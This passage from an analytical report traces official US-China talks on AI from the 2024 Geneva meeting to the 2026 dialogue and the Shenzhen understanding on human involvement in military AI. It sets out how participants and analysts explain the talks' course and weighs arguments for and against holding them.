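The first meeting took place four months later, during trade negotiations. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met a Chinese delegation under Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, after the economic subjects. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the officials discussed a channel through which each government could raise concerns about AI with the other. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

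The two governments announced the results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI" in the name and gives the date as "in November 2026".

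These announcements were much firmer than the August 2024 ones. Both governments published the commitment and named a month for it. The Trump administration also accepted talks on benefits as well as risks, which settled a disagreement over scope that dated back to Woodside.

### A second round or a new channel?

These talks were arguably the second round, two years late. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue exchanges "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", as quoted in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Chinese officials had also called the Geneva talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". Guo repeated China's view that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, which its delegation had argued in Geneva. Both governments' September texts refer to the "next" exchange, so they evidently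 thought that at least one had already taken place.

The case for a new channel is stronger. Guo had said in May that the presidents agreed to *launch* a dialogue, and in September both governments said they were *establishing* one, which suggests they did not think one already existed. The previous exchange they had in mind was most likely the New York meeting a few days earlier, which the commerce ministry had just called the first. None of these announcements mentions the Geneva meeting or the agreement that China reported in August 2024.

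The two governments' chief economic negotiators led the talks in New York, whereas diplomats and White House staff had led those in Geneva. The AI talks had moved to the Treasury, one of the departments to which American officials had earlier directed the chip dispute to keep it out of the AI talks.

The August 2024 agreement therefore seems to have lapsed, and the 2026 dialogue took over much of its purpose under new leadership. China could still use Guo's wording to claim continuity.

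### Shenzhen and the November deadline

Bessent gave the fullest description of the new dialogue on 10 November 2026, in a speech in New York before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. This agenda is more technical than the one for the Geneva talks, before which the Americans had ruled out technical collaboration.

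Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version would leave smaller operations to machines.

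Either version covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi had agreed to a written formula, whereas Bessent was on television summarizing a conversation, and "involved" is weaker than "control". More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

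AsiaOne's report does not mention the exchange the two governments had promised for November. Officials may have held it alongside the summit, or the presidents' discussion may have taken its place. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls again, this time to cover the chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

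## How participants and analysts explain the course of the AI talks

The official record shows that the second round of AI talks lapsed, but not why. Several Americans who worked on the talks have since given explanations, most of them in May 2026, when Trump was about to discuss the subject with Xi. They were defending their own work, and some were also criticizing the administration that replaced theirs.

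### What the Americans remember of Geneva

On 11 May 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the Los Angeles Times published *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which draws on four people who attended the Geneva talks. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the Americans' fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not give their names or nationalities, but they describe the talks from the American side, and it quotes no Chinese official.

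Keaten and Chan reported at the time that China publicly complained about "restrictions and pressure", which supports the claim about export controls. The claim about high hopes is harder to reconcile with the record, because American officials had told reporters beforehand to expect very little. The officials may have privately hoped for more, or they may now remember more disappointment than they felt at the time.

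Sullivan said in an interview for the same article that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they worried less about the most extreme risks. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while China concentrated on using AI across its economy, so talk of systems escaping human control struck Chinese officials as "a bit abstract". Sullivan believed that Xi and Wang authorized the talks because they sincerely saw a need for cooperation, but that they felt considerably less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

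Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever that uninterested in AGI. He thinks it fell behind unintentionally. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that leaders of China's top labs complain openly of lacking the computing power to keep up.

Both men could be right, because the heads of Chinese labs were not the officials who set policy for Geneva. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gives some support to Sullivan's view of the officials. He said that the first version of a framework on AI risks, drawn up under China's internet regulator, contained very little of what Americans call AI safety. That version came out in September 2024, within weeks of Sullivan's visit. The 2025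 revision gave more space to misuse and loss of control.

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled in the same conversation that China at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" when they proposed discussing AI. Chinese officials were unhappy about the export controls and the growing competition. He said they agreed to talk when they saw that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership, and that they would give up little by talking. Those considerations gave China little reason to press for another meeting after the first.

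In an essay written for Project Syndicate in 2025 and republished as *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but calls the fact that it took place "an important step". He says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he does not name them.

Sullivan gives more weight to the Lima statement, which he says took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be publicly breaking with Russia by agreeing to it. Biden and Xi issued the statement a year and a day after they met at Woodside, so if Sullivan is right, negotiations had begun by about the time of that summit, six months before the Geneva talks.

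Accounts differ on whether the Geneva delegates discussed nuclear decisions. VOV World reported in November 2024 that they probably had not. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, attributes the nuclear statement to the Geneva dialogue. None of the three gives a source for its claim.

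The Geneva meeting seems unlikely to have been devoted to military AI, since neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in ChinaTalk in September 2026 that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. If he is right, that group probably did the detailed work, and the Geneva delegates may have discussed nuclear war only in general terms.

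### Why there was no second round

The AI delegations met in Geneva six months after the Woodside summit, sooner than the theater commanders, who took almost ten months to hold their first call. It is puzzling that the AI delegations did not meet again, even though military officers kept meeting and Chinese police kept making arrests in drug cases.

The suspicion that Sullivan describes is consistent with this difference if it was a specific fear that the Americans would use safety to hold China back in AI, where it was already behind. The export controls gave Chinese officials some reason for that fear. A telephone call between commanders does not limit what China can build, and controls on fentanyl precursors do not weaken it against the United States, but limits on AI might do both. General distrust does not explain the difference, because China distrusted the US military as well and still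 resumed talks with it. Kimmel recalls that China had suspended military and law enforcement dialogues in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

Chinese scholars who wrote about AI talks around the time of the May 2026 summit had similar concerns. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views the newsletter summarizes, wants both countries to share reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States wrote alone. She would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and nuclear command, so that "AI security" does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a say.

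Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing were similarly cautious. Xiao Qian called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on narrow subjects. Sun Chenghao favored adding detailed rules to the Lima statement but considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. None of these scholars speaks for the government, and none describes in the newsletter what happened in Geneva. But their proposals suggest that Chinese specialists were willing to discuss AI risks if the Americans did not set all the terms.

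The dispute over export controls also did not make talks impossible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of their New York talks in September 2026. China therefore agreed to discuss AI without winning the concession its delegates reportedly sought in Geneva.

Several American analysts blame the choice of delegates instead. Scott Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander agree. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, largely contradicts this account of the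 US team, saying that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and that generalists from the White House and the diplomatic service ran the American side.

The delegations listed in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) do not fit either account well. China did not send only diplomats, and the two American leaders specialized in technology policy, which does not require knowing how to test an AI model. The Commerce Department officials with them could have been technical experts or trade officials, because the department includes both the government's main AI testing body and the export control office.

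Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar and former US official, has a better-supported explanation, poor preparation. In a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The two governments' differing announcements before the meeting support his account. Military officers and drug investigators had an easier task, because they were mostly returning to work their governments had done together before. But poor preparation explains one bad meeting better than it explains the lack of a second, which the two sides could have prepared more carefully.

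The Asia Society traces the problem to an "expertise-authority gap". It argues that in both governments, the people who know how to test advanced AI models are not the ones with power over them. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block the release of a model. China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that handle AI at home. The Asia Society argues that two presidents get "a channel, not a process" when they endorse talks under these conditions.

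This fits the contrast with the other Woodside subjects. The two theater commanders were in charge of the forces they discussed, and Chinese authorities could put a chemical under legal control or arrest a trafficker without creating a new institution. But the gap helps more to explain why the AI talks achieved little than why they stopped, because two governments can hold a second meeting without an agency that tests models. They also started talking again in 2026, although the Asia Society thinks neither has closed the gap. The new talks were led by trade negotiators, who have more political authority than the Geneva delegates but no obvious advantage in technical knowledge.

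The Asia Society also claims that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US government "primarily" because generalists staffed it. Officials who had worked on the channel blame the new administration. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested. Gewirtz recalled Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocking AI safety. Both men served under Biden and have reason to fault his successor, but Geopolitechs gave a similar account. The two militaries' crisis communications group, however, kept meeting under Trump.

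The change of government therefore explains the course of the talks for most of 2025, but not for the nearly five months between Sullivan's visit and Trump's inauguration. Chinese officials may have preferred to wait for the US election. If so, they still went ahead with the commanders' call in September and the crisis communications meeting in October, and Xi agreed to the Lima statement after Trump had won.

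The most likely explanation for those months is that neither government wanted a second round enough to arrange one. Sullivan says this was true of the Chinese, and American officials kept putting drugs and military contact first.

The revival of the talks in 2026 also suggests that urgency mattered. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and said it would not release the model publicly. Within weeks, an administration that had dismissed AI safety was planning to raise it with Xi. The distrust, the export controls and the gap between expertise and authority all remained, but the danger now seemed much more immediate. The change seems to have come first in Washington, since Sheehan's impression in May was that the Americans were the ones pushing the subject. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders now feel more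 urgency too.

### Arguments for and against official talks

Many in Washington doubt that talks with China on AI are worth holding. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, and that they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor.

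Critics can point to earlier agreements, such as the two governments' 2015 pledge not to knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He also describes the hawks' view that China benefits from long negotiations that change nothing, and that its officials may use words such as "secure and controllable" to mean protection from foreign threats. The Los Angeles Times adds that China has often claimed to be behind to win concessions, as when it joined the World Trade Organization. Remler wants the Trump administration to keep its expectations "clear-eyed" and tied to American interests.

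Sheehan favours technical exchanges but admits they carry a risk, because learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build that ability.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for expecting less from the talks. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns about threats and testing. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He argues that American officials would not have to take Chinese assurances on trust, because a long discussion usually makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That depends on China sending people who know what its labs are doing, which the Asia Society expects to be difficult. Sheehan would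 walk away from the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to bargain for looser chip controls.

Singer also rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". He would bar each side from explaining how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or from sharing specialized knowledge in fields such as biology. He is more hopeful now than he was about the 2024 talks because Chinese researchers have begun testing for extreme risks themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that Shanghai AI Lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

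MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the Lima statement as a model. They write that each president supported human control of nuclear weapons because he thought it a good idea, not in return for the other's promise, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Because such statements express what each side already supports, they are easier to reach than binding agreements but may change little about what either country does.

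Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks as a source of intelligence. According to Chow, she told an audience in July 2026 that the talks help the United States understand where China is going with AI, what its vulnerabilities are and even how to exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give Chinese officials more reason to suspect a trap.

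Kimmel accepts many of the hawks' criticisms but still thinks the two countries can usefully share information about dangers that threaten both. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every subject. The survey is very small and Kimmel found most participants through his own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less from such talks than AI safety specialists do.

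Experts at a Brookings event in October 2026 also favoured modest aims, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage and that standards and guidelines were more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought even a limited official dialogue would matter because it would give people in China a "green light from the top" to take part.

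Even a modest arrangement can fail in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff their new channel for AI incidents or what would happen after an alert.
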